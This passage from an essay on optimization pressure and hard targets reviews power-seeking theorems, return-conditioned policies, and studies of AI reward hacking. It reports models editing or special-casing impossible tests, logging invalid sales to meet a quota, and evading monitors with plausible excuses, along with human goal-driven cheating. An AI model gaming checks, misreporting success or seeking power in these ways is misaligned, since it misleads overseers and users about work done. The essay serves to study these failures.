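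Soares makes a related argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). The AI systems of the time were bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and showed little behaviour that looked like wanting. Soares claims that these are more or less the same fact. By "wanting" he means that a system keeps turning back toward its target when something gets in the way, whether or not it feels anything. If he is right, systems that persist in this way will have an advantage when a target can only be reached through a long project. We still can't infer how such a system would treat people who get in its way, because getting around a supervisor takes different means from getting around a shortage of parts.

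Extra resources barely help with some hard tasks. If success depends on a single insight that neither money nor staff make more likely, a plan that gathers resources is as likely to succeed as one that doesn't, however hard the task is. Gathering resources can even reduce the chance of success, since it takes time and attracts attention. If it halves the chance, resource-gathering plans fall from 1 percent of successful plans to 0.5 percent.

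In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo points out that AI systems have solved several "grand challenges", including chess, while being far less general than people had expected would be necessary. If a chess program can only choose legal moves, none of its winning plans can involve acquiring anything beyond the board. How hard people find a task is therefore a poor guide to how much gaining power would help with it.

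### What the retargetability theorems prove

The ratio varies from task to task, but a general result about goals could still be informative. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that for most goals in certain environments, the best policy is to keep options open and avoid being switched off or killed. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended this result to agents that don't maximize, including satisficers that pick uniformly at random among the options whose expected value reaches a threshold.

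They illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and each represents a different goal.

With a threshold of 3, two of the three outcomes always pass. In two of the six assignments, death has the value 0, so only the fruits pass and the satisficer is certain to survive. In the other four, death passes along with one fruit, so the satisficer survives half the time. Survival is therefore at least as likely as death in all six assignments, and more likely in two.

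The general result compares a set of outcomes A with a larger set B that contains n copies of A, meaning that n different swaps of outcomes each turn A into a part of B without disturbing the other copies or changing the full set of options. In Pac-Man, A is death, B contains the two fruits and n is 2. Among all rearrangements of any assignment of values, those that make the agent more likely to end up in B than in A outnumber those that do the opposite by at least n to 1. The proof shows that each rearrangement favouring A yields n others favouring B, and that no two of these are the same.

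The result also holds for maximizers, for agents that always seek the lowest value, for agents that draw k options at random and take the best, and for some quantilizers. More generally, it applies to any agent whose choice depends only on the expected values of its options. So satisficing alone doesn't remove the tendency that Turner and colleagues found in maximizers.

However, the theorem holds for every threshold, so it doesn't show that the tendency grows as the target rises. In the Pac-Man example, with a threshold of 3, the chance of survival averages two thirds over the six assignments. With a threshold of 7, only the outcome worth 10 passes, so survival is certain in four assignments and impossible in two, which again averages two thirds. With a threshold of 0, everything passes and the chance is two thirds in each assignment. Each outcome gets each value equally often across the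 assignments, so the average always equals the survivors' share of the outcomes. The hard target mattered in the resource calculation because some plans succeeded more often than others, and the theorem doesn't include such differences.

Turner and Tadepalli link power-seeking to the ability of the algorithm that trains the agent. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that can reach any of them will leave the room under most assignments of value. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, whichever final screen is rewarded. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better and can train agents to go almost anywhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be easier to redirect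 toward new outcomes, and that the agents these methods train will therefore tend to seek power.

In the technical sense used here, an agent seeks power when it moves to situations from which it could do well at a wide range of goals, for example by leaving a room. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build AI that seeks power over the world. The results are not concerning if the AI's aims agree with people's, and they don't apply if nobody can redirect the agent toward other outcomes.

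Their result for quantilizers assumes a base distribution in which every option is equally likely. This matters if the system instead samples from the actions of careful people, who may hardly ever propose seizing resources even if there are many ways to do it. The number of ways would then be a poor guide to what the system will pick.

### Doubts about drawing goals at random

The theorem counts goals, so it predicts what a given agent will do only if training is about as likely to produce one rearrangement of values as another. A footnote in the 2022 paper refers to Turner's argument that rewards shape a trained network without ensuring that it will pursue reward. He has since written that he sometimes fantasizes about retracting the 2021 paper, so that it will stop misleading people into thinking that optimal policies are practically useful for predicting what training produces.

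Bostrom argued that self-preservation, keeping one's goals, self-improvement and acquiring resources are useful means to a wide range of ends. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks whether a rational agent with randomly selected desires would be biased toward these means. He finds that it would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping its desires, and toward choices that leave it more options later, but not toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concludes that this gives weak support at best to Bostrom's view that superintelligent machines would probably lead to catastrophe.

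A bias toward having more choices can also be very small. If each outcome's value is an independent random draw, the best of two outcomes beats a single one two thirds of the time, as in Pac-Man, but the best of 11 beats the best of 10 only 52 percent of the time. An agent that already has many options would have little reason to pursue more, at least if its goal is random.

Gallow's result offers limited reassurance to someone who sets an ambitious target, because they aren't choosing a goal at random. Many random goals are easy to satisfy or have nothing to do with money and equipment, but "eradicate this disease everywhere" depends heavily on both. A designer can therefore accept that there is no general bias toward resources and still expect an agent with this target to have one.

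In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney reaches a more mixed conclusion. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that this helps much with prediction, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, whether a large laboratory gives someone more power than a seat in parliament depends on whether they want a new compound or a new law. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any goal.

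Knowing the target removes part of this difficulty. If we know the chemist's target, we know to watch for resources such as laboratory equipment. On Tarsney's account, then, people who know a system's target are best placed to predict how it might seek power, provided that the system is really pursuing that target.

### Whether it matters who wrote the plan

Shah's objections concern the planner's goals. He agreed with Yudkowsky that high-impact plans require reasoning about consequences and that such reasoning is frightening. But he thought the reasoning dangerous only when it serves a bad goal, and he saw a real chance that the planner's goal would be good enough without much special effort.

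Shah tested this by asking whether Soares, if he were more intelligent, could write a plan that helps an alien civilization improve its world and leaves the aliens able to correct him. Soares said he could but would not be motivated to. Shah inferred that a plan is dangerous only if its author has bad motives. Soares replied that the hard part is aiming a powerful optimizer at anything in particular. He agreed that the problem would be mostly solved if there were an optimizer that only produced plans for achieving a given goal while accepting correction.

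Shah later decided that he had misunderstood the claim that the plan itself is dangerous. He had taken it to mean that any plan capable of such a feat is dangerous, whoever writes it, which he thought was obviously false when the planner means well. He now took Yudkowsky to mean that reading the plan adds no safety, because a superintelligence with bad motives would choose a plan that convinces its readers and still serves its own ends. On this interpretation, a planner's other motives matter, but its reason for stopping may not matter much.

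The resource calculation can account for this, because a planner's motives affect which plans it proposes. Suppose a well-motivated planner proposes resource-gathering plans only once in a million times instead of once in 100. Those plans then make up only about 1 percent of successes on the hard task. But success also becomes about 100 times rarer, falling from one plan in 9,900 to one in 990,000. If the designer won't lower the target, the system has to search much longer or find safe plans that work more often.

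Shah also argued that a safeguard can be worth having even if it doesn't solve the whole problem. When people carry out the plans themselves, a harmful plan has to be complicated enough that they don't notice where it leads, which takes a more intelligent AI. Suppose reviewers reject 99 percent of the resource-gathering plans and none of the others. On the easy task, the share of resource-gathering plans among the successes falls from 1.8 percent to 0.018 percent. On the hard task, it falls only from 99 percent to 50 percent, and the reviewers would have to reject 99.99 percent of the resource-gathering plans to bring it down to 1 percent.

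These figures are based on the assumption that plans get past the reviewers by chance. But approval is a second test a plan must pass, and a system that searches for plans likely to pass it may find ones that reviewers misjudge. Reviewers are most useful when they can follow the whole plan and the system has had no opportunity to learn what persuades them.

Yudkowsky and Shah also disagreed about how confident anyone can be. Shah usually agreed that guaranteeing safety would require solving each problem Yudkowsky raised, but not that failing to solve one made disaster nearly certain. Yudkowsky compared the situation to launching a rocket, where the forces are so large relative to the strength of the materials that mistakes are far more likely to cause an explosion than a smoother flight. The comparison is reasonable for a plan that has to get past many obstacles in a world nobody fully understands,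 but not for a proof that a computer can check line by line.

Yudkowsky listed mild optimization among the properties that might keep an imperfectly built system from turning on its makers. One version he mentioned was to change a system's search code so that it doesn't search as hard as it can. But he regarded this as one of many shallow ideas that he did not expect to save the world. A system that searched less hard might fail at the feats he had in mind.

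### Which tasks fit which assumptions

The argument from plans is most convincing for long projects in the open world, such as building a dominant company, winning a war or eradicating a disease in every country. Money, computing power or influence can remove many separate obstacles in these projects, and even a small advantage at each step compounds. Other people may also resist, and some of the resources that would help belong to someone else.

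The critics' assumptions fit self-contained problems better. Proving a theorem, winning at chess and picking a process from a fixed pool can all be extremely hard, but the system works with the options it is given, and a person or program can check the result. Resources may still matter if the system can obtain them. A theorem prover that can rent more computers no longer has a self-contained problem, and its search may resemble that of the chemist with a million tests.

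"Cure this disease" can be either kind of task. If the system only ranks a fixed list of molecules by computer, extra resources would help little. If it also has to fund clinical trials, recruit patients, win approval and organize manufacturing, the ratio could become very large. Two people may therefore disagree about the risk of the same stated target because they imagine different parts of the job.

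A developer can measure part of this before setting the target by running the same task with small and large budgets and comparing the success rates. If a larger budget helps much more as the task gets harder, a growing share of the successful plans will be plans that enlarge the agent's budget. But measurements on easy versions of the task can mislead. The chemist would not guess from her results at a target of 80 how much extra equipment helps at 95.

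## Testing what happens when the target is out of honest reach

A developer who can't extrapolate from easy versions of a task can set a target that no honest plan can reach and watch what the agent does. The agent may fall short, report that the target is impossible, or pass by cheating. In the chemist's laboratory, faulty processes made up f/(f + p) of the processes that passed. When honest success is impossible, p is zero and every pass is a cheat, so researchers can measure cheating by counting passes.

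A high count of cheating doesn't show that the target's difficulty caused it, because the same agent might cheat as often on a task it could have done honestly. Testing this requires a second, much less common kind of comparison, which keeps the task the same and makes only the honest route harder.

### Policies that take the target as an input

Some learning systems take a target score as an input. The best-known one is from *Decision Transformer* (2021), in which Chen and colleagues trained a model on recorded episodes of video games and simulated robot tasks. The model learned to predict each action from the situation and the return, which is the total reward still to come in that episode. To use the system, a person sets a target return. After each action, the system subtracts the reward it earned from the target and then predicts the next action.

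Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, showed that with unlimited data such a policy picks action a with probability

b(a) × P(return = t, given a) / P(return = t)

Here b(a) is the action's probability in the records and t is the target. If each action's return is fixed, this is conditional sampling with an exact target instead of a minimum.

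*Decision Transformer* found that the achieved return rose with the target on every task. On some Atari games, such as Seaquest, setting a target above the best recorded episode's return produced a return above it too. But *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) later examined several variants of the method and consistently found a significant gap between the requested and achieved returns.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a target far above anything in the data an extrapolation request, and training does not constrain how the policy responds to it. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared Decision Transformer with RvS, a simpler network that receives the situation and the target together, using data from a simulated walking robot that contained mostly poor episodes. RvS's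 return kept up with the target until about the best return in the data and then dropped sharply, while Decision Transformer's held steady.

The researchers suspected that Decision Transformer could ignore an unfamiliar target because it receives the target as a separate input, so they built a version that combines the target and the situation into one input at every step. This version's results followed the target closely but fell quickly once the target went beyond the data. So the original was steady because it could ignore an unreachable target. That is safer than a collapse, but the user gets an ordinary result and no sign that the target was out of reach.

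*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) defines a target as feasible in a given situation if some available action has an expected return that matches it or comes arbitrarily close. A system that could check this reliably could warn the user that a target is infeasible before acting. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025), the system instead learns to choose a target return near the highest that its data support. Raising the target helps at first, but extreme targets can make performance worse.

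### Mistaking luck for skill

Return-conditioned policies can also fail at targets that are within reach. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a gambling example with three actions that appear equally often in the records. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 or loses 6 with equal probability, for an average of −2.5. Among the recorded episodes that ended with exactly 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used the gamble. A policy asked for 1 copies those proportions and earns 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17 on average. More data doesn't help, because the episodes that the policy imitates never include the losing gambles.

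Paster and colleagues' remedy groups the recorded episodes so that the grouping reveals nothing about luck, then labels each episode with the average return of its group. The user then asks for an average instead of a single outcome. They compared this with ordinary return conditioning on three tasks where the best possible policy scores 1:

| Task | Conditioned on the return of each episode | Conditioned on the group average |
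|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2048 (a number puzzle) | 0.57 | 0.81 |

An example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows that a small increase can push a target out of reach. An agent can take a sure payment of 0.99 or play a lottery that pays 1 with a probability of 1 percent and otherwise nothing. When asked for 0.99, it takes the sure payment. When asked for 1, it always plays the lottery, because only lottery players ever got exactly 1, and its expected return falls to 0.01. Unlike the gambler who needed 80 chips, this agent takes a long shot only because its target was rounded up from 0.99 to 1.

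They also prove a limit on how far the expected return can fall below the target:

shortfall ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

H is the number of steps, each worth at most 1 point. ε is the largest chance that the environment departs from its usual response to an action, and α is the probability that the recorded behaviour earns exactly the target return. With ten steps and an ε of one in 10,000, the shortfall is at most 0.08 points if the records reach the target as often as the chemist's processes reach 60. If they reach it only as often as her processes reach 80, the limit rises to 7.4 points out of a possible 10. If they reach it only as often as her processes reach 95, the limit is 2,940 points, which guarantees nothing because only 10 points are available. The limit grows with 1/α, as the limit on harm grew with 1/p.

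If ε is zero, the shortfall disappears and the policy reaches any target the records contain, given unlimited data. With limited data, a rare target is still a problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic environment with episodes of H steps, where the policy needs roughly 10^(H/2) episodes to learn the better first move. For 20 steps, that is ten billion episodes. Methods that learn from individual steps avoid this problem because they can combine good parts of different episodes.

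These policies can't report that a target is impossible, and they are unlikely to invent a cheat because they only repeat and recombine recorded kinds of behaviour. Language-model agents can report that a target is impossible, and they can also invent cheats.

### Coding tests that contradict the instructions

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks with automatic tests and changed the tests so that no correct program could pass. For example, an altered test for a program that recognizes prime numbers requires it to classify 7 as not prime. Some versions change one expected answer, and others add a test that contradicts an existing one. The researchers told the models to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any model whose program passed had therefore broken the instructions.

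They made 103 such tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and 349 from SWE-bench, which uses real faults in large software projects. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer but on only 2.9 percent of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 50 percent and OpenAI's o3 49 percent. More capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Developers have complained about similar behaviour in everyday use.

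In 2025, Palisade Research tested another kind of unreachable target by having models play chess against a much stronger engine. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites that study as evidence that models exploit the rules they are scored by, but calls the setting a toy and aims to test a wider range of settings. Three of its eight settings contain something impossible. Two use programming problems with one wrong test each, one drawing on an easy set of problems and the other on a hard set. The third is a data-entry job in which one of the files describing the work is empty. The checker looks only at the format of the answers, so a model can either invent an answer or point out that the file is empty.

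In a fourth setting, the model has to record confirmed sales from its email on the last day of the quarter, but the valid ones don't add up to its quota. It can reach the quota only by logging an invalid sale, such as one that belongs to a colleague. This setting had one of the three highest average rates of gaming. Every run used the same prompt, though, so we can't tell whether the models would have logged fewer invalid sales with a lower quota.

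Developers also run impossible tasks before releasing their own models. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest, gives figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessor Claude Opus 4.6, with and without a prompt that discourages hacking:

| Impossible task | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, discouraged | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 37.5% | 20.0% | 45.0% | 37.5% |
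| Using a computer through its screen | 13.3% | 3.8% | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The newer model did better in every comparison, but the coding rates are all multiples of 2.5 percent and could come from as few as 40 runs each. With 40 runs, the difference between 37.5 and 45 percent is 15 hacks versus 18, which could easily be chance. Opus 4.6 hacked the computer tasks more often when the prompt discouraged hacking, so a warning isn't a dependable safeguard.

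### Changing the conditions of an impossible task

Zhong and colleagues also kept the contradictory tests and varied the conditions around them. Honest success was impossible before and after each change, so a difference in difficulty can't account for the results:

| Model and tasks | Change | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | Loose prompt to strict prompt | 92% to 1% |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench | Looser prompt to strict prompt | 66% to 54% |
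| Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | Looser prompt to strict prompt | 55% to 50% |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench | Added an option to stop and call for a human | 54% to 9% |
| o3, SWE-bench | Added an option to stop and call for a human | 49% to 12% |
| Average of all models, SWE-bench | One submission to several, with feedback | 33% to 38% |

The loosest prompt asked for a program that followed the description and passed all the tests. Those instructions contradict each other, so it seems harsh to call a model a cheat for obeying the second. But the contradiction explains only part of the behaviour, because GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 percent of the time when the prompt didn't ask them to pass the tests. The strict prompt, which told models to stop if they found a flawed test, reduced cheating much more on the small problems than on the large software projects.

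A way out had much less effect on Opus 4.1 than on GPT-5 and o3. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues likewise found large reductions for models from OpenAI and xAI, but no effect or a slight increase for the others. In the data-entry job, permission to skip an unsolvable task brought the rate below 3 percent for every model except xAI's Grok, whose rate fell to 7 percent. Permission worked less well on the programming problems, perhaps because an empty file makes it easier to see that a task is impossible than a subtly wrong test does. The ability to give up looked like a satisficer's most valuable feature in theory, but its usefulness depends on whether the satisficer can recognize when it should.

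Weak tests also make cheating easier. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored performance on those tasks and prevented cheating by editing the tests, but it didn't stop models from writing code that handled the tested cases specially.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which rewards a model for reaching answers that pass an automatic check. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent. Averaged over the coding settings, it rose by 301 percent, and over the other settings by 43 percent. Some of the increase came from greater ability, because before this training the models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings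 to exploit anything. Giving a model more time to reason raised the rate only slightly, and the error bars overlapped for three of the six models tested.

A loophole also has to be easy enough to find. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), researchers trained a model on problems that leaked the answer, either directly or as a small calculation. When the answer was given directly, the model earned nearly full reward within a few training steps. Each extra step in the calculation delayed this, but every version of the model ended up close to full reward.

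### Making the honest route harder

Neither of the two studies with impossible programming tasks suggests that models cheat more on harder tasks. Zhong and colleagues expected that they might, but found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a SWE-bench task when the original was easier. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, the settings with the highest cheating rates included the easy programming problems but not the hard ones.

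This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the contradictory test makes honest success impossible for easy and hard problems alike. The original difficulty therefore measures how much other work a model has to do before a cheat will pass, not how far the target is out of reach. Zhong and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may still need to understand the software before it can take a shortcut. Suppose a model tries to cheat in 60 percent of runs regardless of difficulty, and its attempts succeed 90 percent of the time on easy problems and 50 percent on hard ones. The recorded cheating rates would be 54 and 30 percent, even though difficulty had no influence on the decision to cheat.

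*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) comes much closer to the comparison we need. It planted two ways to cheat in three games, then made the games harder without removing either, by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and scrambling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Five models played each game at five difficulty levels. For most models and games, the rate of cheating rose with each level.

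Longer games give a model more chances to cheat, which might explain the rise in the two puzzles. It would not explain a rise in Wordle, where the harder levels have fewer turns. Each model played only ten times at each level of each game. If three games out of ten contain a hack, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single rate. All three games are also short and artificial, with loopholes that the researchers added on purpose.

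*BAITBENCH* (2026) found the same tendency in machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. Judges classified 57.1 percent of submissions as hacks, and the rate fell as the datasets grew. The paper suggests that a larger dataset makes the honest pattern easier to find without changing the shortcut. One task has no honest pattern at all, and its rate was only 16.3 percent. This is not strong evidence against the role of difficulty, because the definition of hacking was so narrow. Agents often read the answers they were supposed to predict, but the judges didn't count this as hacking if the final submission didn't use them and scored near chance.

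*Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which compares eight models on twenty coding tasks, provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. More models tended to attempt cheating on tasks where scores varied more, and the two tasks with no cheating attempts were among those with the least variation. The paper treats variable scores as a sign of difficulty. But if a task is so hard that every attempt at it fails, its scores don't vary either, so this measure can't show what happens when a target is completely out of reach. The tasks also differed in other ways, including how easy they were to cheat on.

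Repeated failure may be one link between difficulty and cheating. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories, none about cheating, to find a pattern in the internal activity of each of three open language models that corresponds to a task going badly. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, this pattern grew stronger over the turns before a model cheated. When they moderately reduced it in one model, Qwen3.6-27B, the model cheated less. When they reduced it further, the model began to read failed tests as passed, so a model also seems to need this pattern to notice its own failures.

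The link differs between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal separated runs with a hack from runs with an honest solution, but not from runs that failed honestly. So both cheating and honest failure occurred when a task was going badly, and something else determined which one happened. The table above gives a similar impression. Several rounds of failure and feedback raised the average cheating rate by 5 points, while an explicit way out lowered GPT-5's rate by 45 points.

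As in the resource calculation, the outcome depends on how hard the loophole is to exploit as well as how hard the honest route is. Cheating becomes relatively more effective if only the honest route gets harder, but it can become less common if the loophole gets harder too, as it may in a large software project.

### When cheating counts as success

Most real tasks are hard but possible, so a model may pass honestly or by cheating, and evaluators have to determine which. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. It defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating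 rate of any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheats as failures, which understates a model's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheats left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks. This is consistent with cheating being most common where honest success is hardest, but METR wasn't testing that, and longer tasks may also offer more opportunities to cheat. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often models cheat.

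Counting passes obtained by cheating also inflates the success rate, as it did with the chemist's faulty readings. If an agent succeeds honestly in 2 of 100 attempts and passes by cheating in another 8, its success rate appears to be 10 percent instead of 2 percent.

Developers can't expect to catch all the cheats. Zhong and colleagues gave records of successful cheating to other language models and asked them to flag it. These monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on the LiveCodeBench problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks. Some of the missed cheats came with a plausible excuse, such as a claim that the odd behaviour kept the program compatible with older versions. If a monitor caught half of the 8 cheats in the example, the apparent success rate would still be 6 percent, three times the honest rate.

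### People who miss a target

Psychologists have compared a set target with open-ended effort more directly. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) had 154 students play seven one-minute rounds of a game in which they made words from seven letters. They told one group to do its best. A second group had a goal of nine words per round, and a third had the same goal plus $2 for each round in which they met it. Nine words was the 90th percentile in a trial with other students. Afterwards the students checked their own work, apparently in complete anonymity, and reported for each round whether they had made nine valid words.

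| | Do your best | Goal | Goal with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average valid words per round | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Rounds with nine or more words | 12.0% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Rounds in which students claimed nine or more | 13.5% | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| Students who overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |

In the two groups with a goal, at least 27 percent of the claimed successes were false, compared with at least 11 percent in the group without one. Students with goals overstated their results significantly more often than they understated them, whereas careless counting would produce errors in both directions. Yet the goal was not very ambitious. Students who were just doing their best reached it 12 percent of the time, so it was a target of about 3 bits, close to the chemist's target of 60.

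Money explains little of this. Students with a goal but no payment still overstated more than those without a goal, and the difference between the paid and unpaid goal groups was not statistically significant. Only one student took money for a round they hadn't claimed, and the amount was one dollar. *Motivated to disengage*, a later paper, also argues that the pursuit of rewards doesn't fully explain cheating under high goals.

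Most of the cheating happened when students had nearly reached the goal. Students who overstated some rounds and honestly reported missing the goal in others averaged 7.5 words in the rounds they overstated and 5.0 in the rounds they reported honestly. When paid students made eight words, one short of the goal, they claimed success 48 percent of the time. Schweitzer and colleagues think small lies are easier to justify and near misses are harder to admit. This suggests that an extremely ambitious goal might tempt people to cheat less than one they almost reach. There is little reason to expect the same of an AI agent whose loophole works equally well however far it is from honest success. In the games with planted cheats, hacking increased with difficulty.

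Five years later, *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) turned this concern into a general warning about goal setting. It argued that goals often cause damage because they are specific and challenging, the same qualities that advocates recommended. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham had reviewed nearly 400 studies in 1990, most of which found benefits from such goals. But those studies mostly measured performance, and few checked whether people reported it honestly. A goal can increase both honest work and false reports. In the word game, members of the paid group met the goal about twice as often as those without one, and they also lied about it more.

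The 2004 experiment compared a goal with no goal, so it couldn't show whether harder goals lead to more cheating than easier ones. David Welsh and Lisa Ordóñez tested this in 2014. According to Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*, they gave 159 students a series of paid tasks with high goals, low goals, rising goals, falling goals or an instruction to do their best. High goals produced more cheaters, and the effect grew with the number of high goals in a row. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (2016) gives the researchers' explanation that the goals increased effort at first, but the continued pressure wore people down. Students who started with a high goal also cheated more, even when their later goals were lower. Ordóñez worked on both experiments and their designs differ, so the second supports the first but isn't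 an independent replication.

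## Reaching a hard target with less selection

Lowering a target is the simplest way to reduce the selection needed to reach it. A chemist whose customer needs a yield of 95 can't lower hers, so she can only change how she reaches it.

### Starting from a better pool

Suppose more experienced chemists write down a new pool whose measured yields average 70 instead of 50, with the same spread. A yield of 95 is now 2.5 standard deviations above the mean instead of 4.5, and nearly everything that made the target dangerous improves:

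| At a target of 95 | Pool averaging 50 | Pool averaging 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 in 294,000 | 1 in 161 |
| Optimization pressure (bits) | 18.2 | 7.3 |
| Limit on harm, as a multiple of the pool's own | 294,000 | 161 |
| Faulty share of what passes | 75% | 0.2% |
| Mean true yield of what passes | 59.5 | 92.5 |
| Tests without a disaster needed for a 1% ceiling | 88 million | 48,000 |

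The last column is rough, because the normal curve would put more than a fifth of the passing processes above 100 percent.

The limit on harm is a multiple of the harm from the pool without selection, so it helps only if the new pool is about as safe as the old one. The two limits would be equal if processes in the new pool were about 1,800 times as dangerous. Experienced chemists are unlikely to be that reckless, but a pool can also improve for reasons other than experience.

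Suppose nobody learned any chemistry, and the new pool is just the old one with high-yielding processes made more common. Processes that measure 95 or more are then about 1,800 times as common as before, and selecting them from the new pool makes them another 161 times as likely. The combined factor is 294,000, the same as if she had selected them from the old pool. The chemist sees only the factor of 161, because the rest of the selection happened before her first draw. If the old pool contained a disastrous process with a high yield, she is as likely to end up with it as if she had selected from that pool directly.

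A better pool of plans would probably come from a more capable AI model, and training a model is itself optimization. Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a language model that is trained on human writing and asked how a good person would accomplish a task. Asking about an "extremely capable" good person makes both success and bad outcomes more likely. The model might imitate a biologist whose valuable invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier. If the system also draws many samples and keeps the best, it may pick the plan of a biologist more capable than any alive, or of a deceptive AI posing as one. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

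Sampling also takes a lot of compute, since ten more bits of selection require about 1,000 times as many draws. Jermyn doubts that it can compete with training a bigger model for longer. One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems with no trusted base distribution, in cases where the base is safe and the filter need not be severe. The commenter also suggested training a second model on the filtered plans to avoid the heavy sampling. Drawing good plans would then take little compute, but the second model would already have the selection built in, like the reweighted pool.

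A new source therefore needs its own evidence of safety. The chemist might be able to run 48,000 tests with a robot, and if none ended in disaster, she would have her 1 percent ceiling without assuming anything about how the pool was produced. But a developer whose pool consists of plans for running a company can't test that many.

### Selecting molecules instead of plans

Strong selection is less worrying if none of the options can do much damage. A program that ranks molecules can rank a useless or toxic one first, but the molecule stays on a list until somebody decides to make it. In antibiotic discovery, people are willing to use strong selection under these conditions.

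Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) made the approach well known with *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*. They tested 2,560 approved drugs and natural products on the bacterium *E. coli*, found 120 that stopped most of its growth, and trained a neural network to predict this effect from a molecule's structure. They then used the network to score more than 107 million other molecules. They tested 23 high-scoring ones that had unfamiliar structures and could be bought, and eight worked. Keeping 23 molecules out of 107 million takes about 22 bits of selection, more than the chemist's target of 95 requires.

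Those 22 bits of selection produced a gain of only roughly 3 bits in the laboratory, where 35 percent of the 23 worked, compared with about 5 percent of the original collection. The comparison is loose because the original collection included known drugs and the 23 had to differ from known antibiotics. But it fits the usual pattern in which most of the selection on a proxy is wasted.

In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) designed new molecules. They scored 45.9 million chemical fragments for activity against the bacteria that cause gonorrhoea and against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of drug-resistant infections. They then used two kinds of program to build whole molecules, either around a promising fragment or from scratch, and filtered the results for predicted activity, low toxicity to human cells, novelty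 and ease of manufacture.

| Search | Molecules scored | Tested in the laboratory | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stokes and colleagues, existing molecules | 107 million | 23 | 8 |
| Krishnan and colleagues, gonorrhoea, built on a fragment | 7.5 million | 2 | 1 |
| Krishnan and colleagues, *S. aureus*, built on a fragment | 3.4 million | 0 | 0 |
| Krishnan and colleagues, *S. aureus*, built on a trimmed fragment | 18.3 million | 16 | 1 (weakly) |
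| Krishnan and colleagues, *S. aureus*, built from scratch | 29.0 million | 22 | 6 |

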